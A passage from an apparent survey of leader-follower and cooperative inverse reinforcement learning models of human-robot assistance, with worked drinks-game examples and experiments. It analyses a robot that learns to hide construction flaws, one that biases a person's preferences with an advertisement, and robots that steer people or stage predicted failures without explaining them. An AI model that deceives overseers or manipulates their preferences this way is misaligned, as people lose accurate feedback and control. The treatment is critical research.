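The same problem arises if she is ε-greedy. Suppose she picks the wrong one of two actions 10% of the time but plans as if she never does. She can take a safe option worth 1 or enter a workshop. If the robot leaves the tools out, the workshop is worth 2 when she uses them correctly and −17 when she slips, an average of 0.1. If the robot puts them away, the workshop is worth 0. She aims for the workshop if the tools are out, and the team averages 0.19. If they are put away, she aims for the safe option and the average rises to 0.90. But once she is inside the workshop, the team averages 0.1 more if the robot leaves the tools out.

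A planner that works backwards would open the cupboard and leave the tools out, because it chooses its actions in those states without considering how they affect her earlier choices. The best commitment also depends on where the episode is likely to start, and it can require the robot to take an action that is no longer its best option by then, so the human has to trust the robot to follow through.

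Kleine Büning and colleagues use backward planning as an approximation, but keep two sets of values. One estimates the reward the team will actually get given the human's mistakes, and the other the reward the human expects when planning. In their simulations, this method got more reward than committing to the robot's half of the best joint policy, and its advantage grew as the human became noisier. At β = 20 the two methods were almost equal.

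### The maze and random-environment experiments

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested their learning methods in two kinds of environment. In Maze-Maker, a human and a robot together move a cart around a 7 × 7 grid to collect three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, which disappear once collected. Only the human knows where the rewards are. In each step, the robot unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, and the human tries to move the cart through one of them. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the cart to a random neighbouring cell. With 49 positions and eight combinations of remaining rewards, Maze-Maker has 392 states. The other environments were randomly generated MDPs with 200 states and four actions for each player. The discount factor was 0.9 throughout.

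The baseline was a robot that saw the human respond only to its initial, random policy, as in standard IRL. When the human responded optimally and the robot saw her whole policy, the linear-programming method had much lower regret than the baseline after only a few episodes, averaged over five runs.

In the noisy version, the robot did not know that the human had β = 10. It saw only what happened in each episode, and episodes ended with probability 0.1 at every step. The baseline robot saw as many episodes as the interactive one, but always in the same environment. Both improved over ten runs, but the interactive robot improved much more, so observing the human in new environments was more informative than observing her repeatedly in the same one.

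All of these experiments used simulated humans. They knew the robot's entire policy at the start of each episode and planned around it, which in Maze-Maker means learning a layout of hundreds of states. The noisy human was also exactly Boltzmann-rational, as the robot assumed, so the experiments do not show what happens when the robot's model of the human is wrong.

Kleine Büning and colleagues attribute the gains to intelligent probing, but in both methods the robot commits to the policy that looks best under its current estimate. The experiments did not include a robot that picked a new random policy in every episode, so much of the benefit could come from varying the policy alone.

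### Probing on purpose

*Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared deliberate probing with random variation. The leader tries to learn which of a few hypotheses describes the follower's objective. The follower tracks the leader's path, with some noise, in a way that depends on this objective. For each path it could take, the leader predicts the follower's movements under every hypothesis. It then looks for the path that makes the two most similar predictions as different as possible, so that no pair of hypotheses remains hard to tell apart.

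In one simulation, a leader controlled three vehicles and had to work out which one a follower was pursuing. The method sent the vehicles in different directions, and over 100 runs it brought the leader's beliefs orders of magnitude closer to the truth than random paths did. In the other simulation, a driving assistant suggested a route to learn whether a driver tended to go slower than suggested, as suggested or faster. The method was clearly better than random suggestions only after the first six seconds, which Ward and colleagues attribute to the simpler problem and the road's limits on the leader's path. Purposeful probing therefore helps most when the leader has a lot of freedom.

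The leader's objective in these simulations rewarded information and smooth control, but not the pair's performance at a task. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* presents a purely exploratory method, in which the leader picks the action with the most Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the probabilities of the follower's responses depend on the unknown parameters. It also presents a method that balances this information against the leader's own costs. When both players' costs are quadratic, the leader's strategy provably approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium.

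Both studies give the players separate objectives and simulate the followers. A follower with a separate objective might hide it, a possibility that Ward and colleagues leave for later work. A human who shares the robot's objective has no reason to hide it, so she should be easier to learn from.

### When the human's skill hides the robot's mistakes

Varying the robot's behaviour helps only if the human's response varies with it. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studies a robot that acts first in each round and a human who knows the shared reward perfectly and always gives the best response. Unlike the robot in Maze-Maker, this one sees a noisy version of the reward after each round, but it can still need an enormous number of rounds to learn.

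In the hardest case Zhao and colleagues consider, the human can let the robot's action stand or take over and secure a fixed, fairly good reward. She takes over whenever the robot would do worse than that. The robot then sees the same response and much the same reward after almost everything it tries, so it cannot learn which way to improve. They call this the "curse of expertise". Their example is a driver who always swerves in time, so a self-driving car never learns that its lane changes are dangerous.

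If d is the number of unknown quantities in the reward, the number of rounds needed to bring average regret down to ε grows at least as fast as

(1/ε)^((d − 2)/2)

With d = 12 and ε = 0.1, this is 100,000, up to a constant factor. If the human let the robot control both actions, average regret would fall much faster. Her help raises the reward in each round but prevents failures the robot could have learned from.

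In other tasks, the human's response shows exactly what the robot should have done, as when the robot puts an object in the wrong place and she moves it to the right one. In a game of this type, the robot's total regret over T rounds grows only as fast as log²(T) if it sees her corrections, and as √T if it sees only the rewards.

### When the human is the one who is mistaken

Some studies make the robot the leader because it knows more than the human. Dimitrakakis and colleagues consider a human and a robot that share a known reward but have different models of how the world works. The robot's model is correct, and the robot also knows what the human believes. Their example is a driver who can override an automatic car but overestimates the risk of rare accidents.

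The robot could ignore the disagreement and commit to its half of the best joint policy. They prove that this costs at most

2γD / (1 − γ)²

where D is the largest difference between the two sets of next-state probabilities. At γ = 0.95, the value they use in their simulations, this is 760 × D. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward can't exceed 20, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.026.

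The alternative method works backwards through time. For each action the human might take, it finds the mixture of robot actions that yields the most reward while making her prefer that action, given her beliefs. The robot then picks the best of these combinations. The method is approximate because, here too, a policy that is best from every state may not exist.

In simulations of motorway driving and of gathering food while maintaining a shelter, the human could override the robot but incurred a penalty for doing so. A robot that allowed for her mistaken beliefs did considerably better than one that assumed she shared its own. When the penalty was small, the robot that ignored her beliefs did worse than if both players had acted on those beliefs, because she kept overriding it and incurring the penalty.

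*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) tested a robot that leads with real people. The robot knew the rewards, and the people did not know what the robot could do. Each person worked with a robot arm to clear a table three times. The arm could knock a bin off the table while reaching for the nearer bottle, and it could not lift the farther bottle unless someone had emptied it. The results table shows how many objects ended up in the bins.

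| Robot's action | She clears the cups | She also moves the bin | She also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stays idle** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Picks up the nearer bottle** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Picks up both bottles** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The model assumed that people would at first clear only the cups. It also assumed that after seeing a robot action go wrong, a person had a 90% chance of learning the right response to that action, but learned nothing about how to respond to its other actions. A robot using this model tried to pick up both bottles from the start. Its expected rewards were 0, then 3.6, then 3.96, for a total of 7.56.

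The comparison robot assumed that one failure would teach people how to respond to everything. It picked up the nearer bottle first and then tried for both, expecting a total of 8.56. If people instead learn about one action at a time, this plan earns only 4.6 (1 + 0 + 3.6). In the version where the robot could not check what people had learned, six of the ten people who worked with it did not empty the bottle in the second round.

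Across 60 participants, the robot that expected partial learning earned 42% more when it could not check what they had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked them after each round and told the robot. The learning model had a statistically significant effect. The gains were smaller than the model implies, partly because a few people emptied the bottle without having seen the robot fail. The experiment covered one task with people from a university campus. Still, it shows that a leading robot can benefit from modelling how people adapt, although this robot was informing people, not learning their goals.

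### From probing to steering

When the human leads, the robot cannot set up the situation in which she first chooses, so it cannot influence what that choice reveals. In longer games, it can still ask questions or change the situation before her next move. But in the drinks game, a robot that leads and has a lock learns the drink in one round, while a robot that follows has to rely on the human's mistakes or her willingness to teach.

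The same power allows a robot to push people towards what it calculates is best. Dimitrakakis and colleagues say that the robot can "steer" the human, and their algorithm starts from a target action for her. Kleine Büning and colleagues describe their aim as learning from and cooperating with her, not steering her. Yet when her choices are noisy, their planner also chooses commitments partly for their effect on her behaviour. In the cupboard example, the best commitment is to withhold something she would value so that she stays away.

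Steering of this kind helps her if the robot is right about her goal. But a driver who avoids the fast lane may know the risk and mind accidents more than the robot assumes. A robot that treats her caution as an error will steer her away from what she wants. A penalty for overriding the robot adds to the harm. In the simulations by Dimitrakakis and colleagues, higher penalties brought most of the robots closer to the best possible result, because the mistaken human interfered less. If the robot were mistaken instead, the same penalties would discourage her from correcting it, and it could take the lack of correction as agreement.

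Publishing the robot's policy gives her some protection, because she can see that the kettle is locked and can object, but she may not learn why it is locked. In the table-clearing experiment, people heard that the robot's motors had exceeded their limits. That was true, but the robot had attempted a lift it predicted would fail, because the failure would change what people did next.

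## Choosing between the models: the trade-offs

If a designer would rather not have the robot lead, two models remain. The human can act first in each step, so the robot sees her action before responding, or both can act at once, as in CIRL.

### What the robot knows when it acts

When the human and robot make the same drink in each of two rounds, the best pair of policies in CIRL earns 2.9 on average. If the human acts first, the same code earns 3.9, with 1.9 from the first round and 2 from the second. The CIRL robot learns the drink just as reliably, but only after the first round is over, so it misses one chance to fetch a vessel. The two robots act the same way from the second round onwards, so the difference stays at 1 however many more rounds they play.

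The same reasoning applies to any human who behaves identically in both games. Let c(n) be the average reward that the robot's action adds after the robot has seen n of her actions. Over T rounds, a robot that follows adds c(1) + … + c(T). The CIRL robot is one observation behind, so it adds c(0) + … + c(T − 1). A robot that has seen nothing waits, so c(0) = 0 and the robot that follows adds c(T) more in total. The table gives the team's average total reward over two rounds for four humans.

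| Human | Both act at once | Human acts first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses a code the robot knows** | 2.90 | 3.90 | 1.00 |
| **Literal, β = 5** | 2.14 | 2.59 | 0.45 |
| **Literal, makes no mistakes** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| **Literal, β = 5, with swapped jar labels** | 0.93 | 0.02 | −0.91 |

Seeing the human's action first doesn't help the robot if she always takes the kettle, because the kettle doesn't show which drink she wants. It helps most when her goal keeps changing. If she wants a new drink every round, the CIRL robot's evidence is always out of date, and the team earns 1 per round instead of the 1.9 it would earn if the robot saw her action first.

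### The cost of waiting

A robot that follows has to wait for the human to act. Suppose each wait reduces the robot's payoff by w. Over two rounds, letting the human go first yields 3.9 − 2w, which is more than 2.9 if w is below 0.5. Over ten rounds, w would have to be below 0.1, because the robot waits ten times for the same total benefit of 1.

Once the robot knows which drink she wants, it can stop waiting and fetch the vessel while she is still reaching for the kettle. It then waits only once, however long the game lasts, and following is worthwhile if w is below 1. If she wants a new drink every round, the robot has to wait every round, and each wait is worthwhile if w is below 0.9. Waiting therefore makes most sense at the start of a task and whenever the goal may have changed. In a task like AssistanceZero's building game, where one house takes about 200 human actions, most single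 actions reveal little and waiting for all of them would be slow.

### Computation

Planning one round of the drinks game for both players is harder when the human acts first, because there are 243 pairs of policies to consider instead of 27.

A robot that follows usually fixes a human model in advance, so it doesn't have to plan both agents' policies together. After it sees the human act, it updates its belief and compares only its own actions. A robot that acts at the same time as the human can also fix a model and compare only its own actions, as AssistanceZero does. In either game, the fixed human policy and the robot's best response to it may perform worse than the best joint policy.

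Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm relies on the human acting first to be fast. In the games it covers, the human's action reveals the goal before the robot moves. If both acted at once, the robot would have to choose its first action without knowing the goal.

### Agreeing on a code

The players need an agreed code in both games, because acting first doesn't tell the robot what the kettle means. The games differ in when a misunderstanding hurts the team. Suppose the human uses the kettle for tea and the beans for coffee, but the robot expects the reverse. Over two rounds, the team averages 1.4 if both act at once and 0.9 if she acts first, because a robot that follows her fetches the wrong vessel twice when she wants tea. If she uses her code in both games, acting first is still better as long as the robot is more than one-third likely to expect the right code.

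The earlier mistake can also be useful. If she acts first and the robot brings the coffee press, she sees at once that it has misunderstood. She can then take the tea leaves in the second round, and if the robot goes by the leaves instead of the kettle, the average rises to 2.3. When both act at once, the robot doesn't fetch anything until the second round, which is too late for her to correct a mistake.

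The leader's best strategy may also change if the follower has to learn it. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) studies repeated games in which the follower estimates the leader's strategy from how often she has taken each action. Her strategy then determines both how quickly he learns it and what each of his responses is worth. A strategy that would earn a lot if he already knew it can be highly suboptimal if he has to work it out. In the drinks game, this is a reason for the leader to take the matching jars instead of using the code.

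### Relying on the human model

In the last row of the table, someone has swapped the labels on the jars without the robot knowing. Both robots misread the human, but the one that follows acts on its misreading a round earlier and loses 0.91 more. The other robot only delays the harm, since after many rounds either robot is sure of the wrong drink and lowers the team's reward by almost 2 each round.

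A robot that follows can protect itself if it has some doubt about its human model, by ignoring the action it has just seen and waiting. It then gets the same payoff in that round as the CIRL robot, which can't respond to an action it hasn't seen. A robot that considers only one human model has no such doubt, so it lacks this protection. Milli and Dragan's ranking of matched and mismatched pairs holds in any game with a shared payoff, so it doesn't favour either order of play.

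### When nobody moves first

*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020) defines the players' roles without reference to time. A leader's decision can depend on what she observes of the world, and a follower's can depend on that and on the leader's decision. The robot is a follower because its action can depend on the human's current action. If she starts to move half a second before the robot does, but the robot has already planned its movement, she isn't the leader in the model's sense.

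Fast physical tasks often fail this test. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) simulates a human and a robot steering the same system. The robot picks an action every 0.06 seconds and holds it until the next interval, while the human keeps acting. The robot therefore responds to what the human did in the previous interval, as a CIRL robot would.

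That lag hardly matters for learning a goal that stays the same for minutes, since the robot is only one very short step behind. It matters more for reacting to the person's movement. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 6 cm in 0.06 seconds, so a robot handing over a cup of coffee needs to predict where the hand will be.

The same difficulty arises when the robot leads. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) start from a general model in which each player sees only the other's previous actions. To derive the usual Stackelberg robot from it, they have to assume that the human sees the robot's whole sequence of future actions before responding, which a driver beside an autonomous car cannot do.

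### Does CIRL assume a human who plays her part?

Critics of CIRL object that the robot interprets the human as if she were playing her half of the optimal solution, even when it has good evidence that she isn't. They accept that the robot will still learn the right goal if she is only noisy or slightly biased, but other kinds of mistake can lead it to a badly wrong one.

Suppose a person can't solve a puzzle without a hint. A robot that models her as optimal assumes she would solve it if she wanted to, so when she gives up, it concludes that she doesn't care about the puzzle. If giving a hint has any downside, the robot never gives one.

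Another example concerns someone whose preferences are circular. When offered two options at a time, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A. When offered all three, she picks C half the time, B a third of the time and A the rest. In the robot's model, A is worth nothing, and either B is worth 10 and C is worth 5, or the reverse. Showing her all three options carries a penalty of 1, so the robot shows her only B and C. She picks B, and the robot infers with high confidence that B is her favourite. If it had shown her all three, she would have chosen C more often than B.

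In the most worrying example, a robot builds houses and the human approves or rejects each one. A rejected house is worth 0. If the robot builds openly, 80% of the houses are flawless, and an approved house is worth 10. If it instead hides any flaws, an approved house is worth 11 if the human doesn't mind being deceived and −100 if she does.

Suppose the robot thinks the human is equally likely to mind being deceived or not. If she played perfectly, she would reject a deceptive house whenever she minded, so trying one seems safe. The first deceptive house is worth 5.5 on average, compared with 8 for an open house, but if she approves it, the robot expects 11 instead of 8 from every later house. Trying one is therefore worthwhile if the robot has at least two more houses to build afterwards. But a real person can't see the hidden flaws, so she approves the house even if she minds being deceived.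 The robot then concludes that she doesn't mind and keeps building deceptive houses.

One reply is that CIRL doesn't require the human to play perfectly. Malik and colleagues showed how to plan with other models of the human, and the right model solves the problem of the house. If the robot knows that she approves any house that looks flawless, it can't learn from her approval whether she minds. A deceptive house is then worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 100 = −44.5 on average, so the robot builds openly. Another reply is that every method of learning from an irrational person must assume something about how she errs, so the objection isn't specific to CIRL.

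Both replies are correct, but the designer still has to find the right model. No Boltzmann model can represent the circular preferences, because the values of three options can't each be higher than the next in a circle.

Making the robot a follower helps only a little. In practice, a follower responds to a model of the human, as a CIRL robot can. If the human gives up on the puzzle before the robot acts, a robot with the wrong model of her draws the same wrong conclusion. A robot that only follows can't choose which options she sees at the start, so the circular example can't arise in a one-round game. The problem returns in longer games, because the robot's response in one round sets up her choice in the next.

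### Can the robot gain by biasing what it learns?

Another objection is that a robot that learns goals from behaviour may have an incentive to change the behaviour. Suppose that helping a coffee drinker adds 1 to the team's reward, but helping a tea drinker adds only 0.2 because the teapot is hard to reach. Before the human picks anything up, the robot can play an advertisement that makes her act like a coffee drinker whatever she wants. If the robot treats her later behaviour as proof of her goal, it expects to add 1 after playing the advertisement, compared with an average of 0.6 without it if both goals are equally likely. It therefore plays the advertisement, and half the time it brings a coffee press to someone who wanted tea.

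In CIRL as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, the goal θ is fixed before play begins, and the robot gets no reward for satisfying a different one. If the robot's model of the human includes the advertisement's effect, the robot knows that her choices afterwards carry no information about the drink. It could then only guess, and since guessing coffee is worth −0.5 on average, it would wait and add nothing. If it played the advertisement, it would lose the 0.6 it could otherwise have added, so it has a good reason not to.

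This reply assumes that the robot can tell which of its actions manipulate her. The critics answer that if it always could, there would be no problem to solve. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies, because her behaviour alone doesn't show whether the advertisement changed her goal, distorted her choices or reminded her of what she likes.

A designer could try to avoid the question by letting goals depend on the past, so that one possible goal is "tea normally, but coffee after the advertisement". That goal fits her behaviour exactly, and a robot that infers it is learning a fixed fact about her, but the robot still decides which half of the goal will apply. Her behaviour doesn't determine how the rewards in the two halves compare, because doubling every reward in the coffee half would leave all her choices unchanged while making the advertisement look twice as attractive to the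 robot. The robot's decision would therefore depend on its prior. A designer could pick a prior that makes the halves equally attractive, but would first need to know which goals are mixtures of others, and that depends on how the designer describes them.

The order of actions matters more for this objection than for the previous one. If the human acts first, or both act at once, the robot can't influence her first action, so she can use it to show what she wants or to object to being manipulated. A robot that leads could play the advertisement before she acts. However, her first action protects her only if she foresees the manipulation and can express her objection to it, which she can't do with a kettle and two jars.

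### Why fix the roles at all?

The best order of play depends on the human. Suppose she makes no mistakes and ignores the robot, and the game lasts two rounds. If she always acts first and the robot only responds, the team earns 2. If the robot leads by locking the kettle away for the first round and otherwise waits until the second, the team earns 2.8. If the robot leads and then follows within a single round, by locking the kettle and then responding to the jar she picks up, the team earns 3.8, provided that turning the lock takes no extra time.

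Most models fix the leader and follower roles in advance. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), an outside switch sets the driving controller's role. At 1, the controller's car leads and plans around the other car's best response; at 0, it follows. The controller applies this setting without checking whether the other driver agrees.

Sagheb and colleagues found in two studies that people change how they respond to a leading robot over time. An autonomous car treated each encounter with a human driver as a new Stackelberg game, moved first and tried to slow the driver down. The drivers earned points for making progress, so they and the car had different rewards. Forty-five people chose online whether to yield or pass, and ten drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant met the autonomous car on a highway, at an intersection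 and at a roundabout, 12 times in each setting.

By the end, the online participants passed the car significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where few had yielded at the start. The ten drivers got significantly further in all three settings. They had practised beforehand until they reached expert-level scores, so general improvement in their driving probably does not explain the gain.

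Sagheb and colleagues then simulated a human who switches between moving second and moving first. She starts by moving second. If the car has merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters, she becomes more aggressive and moves first, and after a crash she goes back to moving second. Over 100 encounters, a robot that tracked these changes slowed her down more, crashed less and earned more reward than one that played the same Stackelberg game every time. All three differences were statistically significant. The test favoured the tracking robot, because it started with the two possible roles and only had to infer which one she was playing.

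Two more experiments used real people. In one, 11 people repeatedly crossed a room in the path of a drone, 25 times with a fixed Stackelberg controller and 25 times with one that made its intentions hard to read by varying how close a person had to come before the drone gave way. The drone spent significantly more time backing off with the Stackelberg controller. With that controller, it also backed off more in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, as would be expected if people were learning to exploit it, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

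In the other study, 20 people drove alongside three versions of the autonomous car, with 60 encounters each: the Stackelberg car, the same car with random noise added to its actions, and one that modelled how drivers adapt. The adaptive car slowed people down more than the other two. It also had fewer collisions than either at the intersection, and about as many as the noisy car on the highway. People found the adaptive car the hardest to predict.

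The studies give good evidence that a fixed model of how people respond becomes inaccurate within a few dozen encounters. The remedies are less useful for assistance, because unpredictability helps a car get a driver to yield, while a robot that shares a person's goal benefits when that person knows what it will do.

### Sharing the lead

*Task Selection and Planning in Human-Robot Collaborative Processes*, by Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues, lets either partner lead. Leading here means assigning tasks to the other, which is separate from moving first. In the simulation, a human and a robot fill 20 boxes with coloured objects in a pattern the human has to remember. Each can choose a task or leave an object in the other's tray as an instruction. The robot uses Bayes' rule to estimate how much the human prefers to follow and how often she makes mistakes. It gives fewer instructions to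 someone who likes to lead, unless she keeps getting the pattern wrong.

The table compares this robot with one that assumes the human is accurate and happy to follow. It shows averages over ten simulated runs with a human who prefers to lead.

| Her error rate | Mistakes, adaptive robot | Mistakes, other robot | Robot's total time, adaptive | Robot's total time, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.9 | 1.4 | 149.2 s | 140.8 s |
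| **0.4** | 3.1 | 5.0 | 160.5 s | 149.3 s |
| **0.8** | 8.5 | 11.4 | 172.1 s | 200.1 s |

Adapting reduced mistakes at every error rate, but it saved time only when she was wrong very often. At the two lower rates, the team took about 6% and 7.5% longer. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues describe the overall result as a significant improvement in performance, but that claim is too strong for ten runs with no measure of spread. No real people took part, so the study can't show whether a person would accept the delay in exchange for being allowed to lead.

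### Inferring who leads

A robot can also try to infer the other player's role from its behaviour. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) does this for two cars approaching an intersection. A leader in this model expects the other car to yield and plans accordingly. A follower chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome across all the leader's possible actions, so unlike a Stackelberg follower, it doesn't respond to a move it has seen. The two cars can both believe they are the leader, or both believe they are the follower.

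Each car estimates the other's role in three steps:

1. It predicts where the other car would be now if it were a leader, and where it would be if it were a follower.
2. It compares both predictions with the car's actual position.
3. It raises the probability of the role whose prediction came closer, using Bayes' rule.

The simulated human driver tends to take the opposite role from the one she thinks the autonomous car has. If its planner accounts for this, the car can approach in a way that makes it look like a leader, so that she becomes a follower.

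He and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each case, with no collisions. When both cars used the basic role model and the human started as leader, she always crossed first. When the autonomous car's planning accounted for her willingness to change roles, it crossed first in 87.8% of runs. It still crossed first in 78.1% of runs when it assumed she would always switch roles but she switched only 30% of the time.

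Underestimating her willingness to switch had a much larger effect. When she would always switch, the car went first in 78.9% of runs if it put the chance of her switching at 98%, and in none if it put the chance at 95%. The car's safety rule allows a collision risk of at most 2%, and He and colleagues link the drop to this rule. The simulated driver used the same model of roles that the car used to interpret her, and the two had separate objectives.

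A human and robot who share a goal don't compete over who goes first, but the robot still has to interpret hesitation. Suppose that in the kitchen, a person who is leading pauses 10% of the time and one who is waiting for the robot pauses 80% of the time. If the two roles were equally likely beforehand, a pause makes it 89% likely that she is waiting, and the robot should act. But in the cooking task that Fisac and colleagues simulated, the human's pause signaled which dish she wanted, and a robot that considered only her role would miss that information.

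### Estimating how far the human thinks ahead

The method of Ascencio Trejo and colleagues estimates the human's level of reasoning while the task is under way. Before the interaction, they compute five candidate human policies. The simplest candidate ignores the robot, and each later one best-responds to a robot that expects the candidate before it. During the task, the robot repeats the following steps every 0.06 seconds:

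1. For each candidate j, it simulates how the system would have moved if she had followed that policy.
2. It measures the gap ρ(j) between the simulated and actual movement and adds it to a running total, R(j) ← λR(j) + ρ(j). A value of λ below 1 makes old evidence count for less.
3. It gives each candidate a probability proportional to exp(−βR(j)).
4. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all five candidates.

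The robot measures only the effect of the human's input on the system. In this formula, β controls how quickly the evidence changes the probabilities, but it doesn't measure her rationality.

The test used a standard stabilisation problem and three simulated humans, each of whom switched at random between the five policies with fixed probabilities. Within eight seconds, the divergence between the true and estimated probabilities fell from 0.43–0.47 to 0.002–0.042. The robot's accumulated cost was 112, compared with 188 for a robot that responded only to the most likely policy and 155 for one that averaged its stored responses to all five.

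Part of that saving came from leaving more of the work to the human. The robot's effort was 26, compared with 182 and 122 under the two alternatives, while the human's effort was 4% and 8% higher, respectively. The comparison also used only one starting state. The researchers tested their own method from 50 starting states, and its cost varied widely (mean 92, standard deviation 53), but they report no such figures for the alternatives.

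The test was easy in other ways too. The simulated humans drew all their actions from the five policies the robot already had, and Ascencio Trejo and colleagues note that the method can't identify behaviour outside that set. They also set λ to 1, so the robot never discounted old evidence, and none of the humans changed her habits during the task. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the robot would adapt to someone who learns to think further ahead.

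The robot also knew the goal. In an assistance game it would have to infer both the goal and how the human reasons, and a single action can leave both uncertain. Suppose the human is equally likely to be literal and always take the kettle, or to use a code, taking the kettle for tea and the beans for coffee. If the robot sees her take the kettle, its belief that she wants tea rises to exactly two-thirds, where fetching the teapot is worth no more than waiting. If they make more drinks together, the robot will learn that she is using the code the first time she takes the beans.
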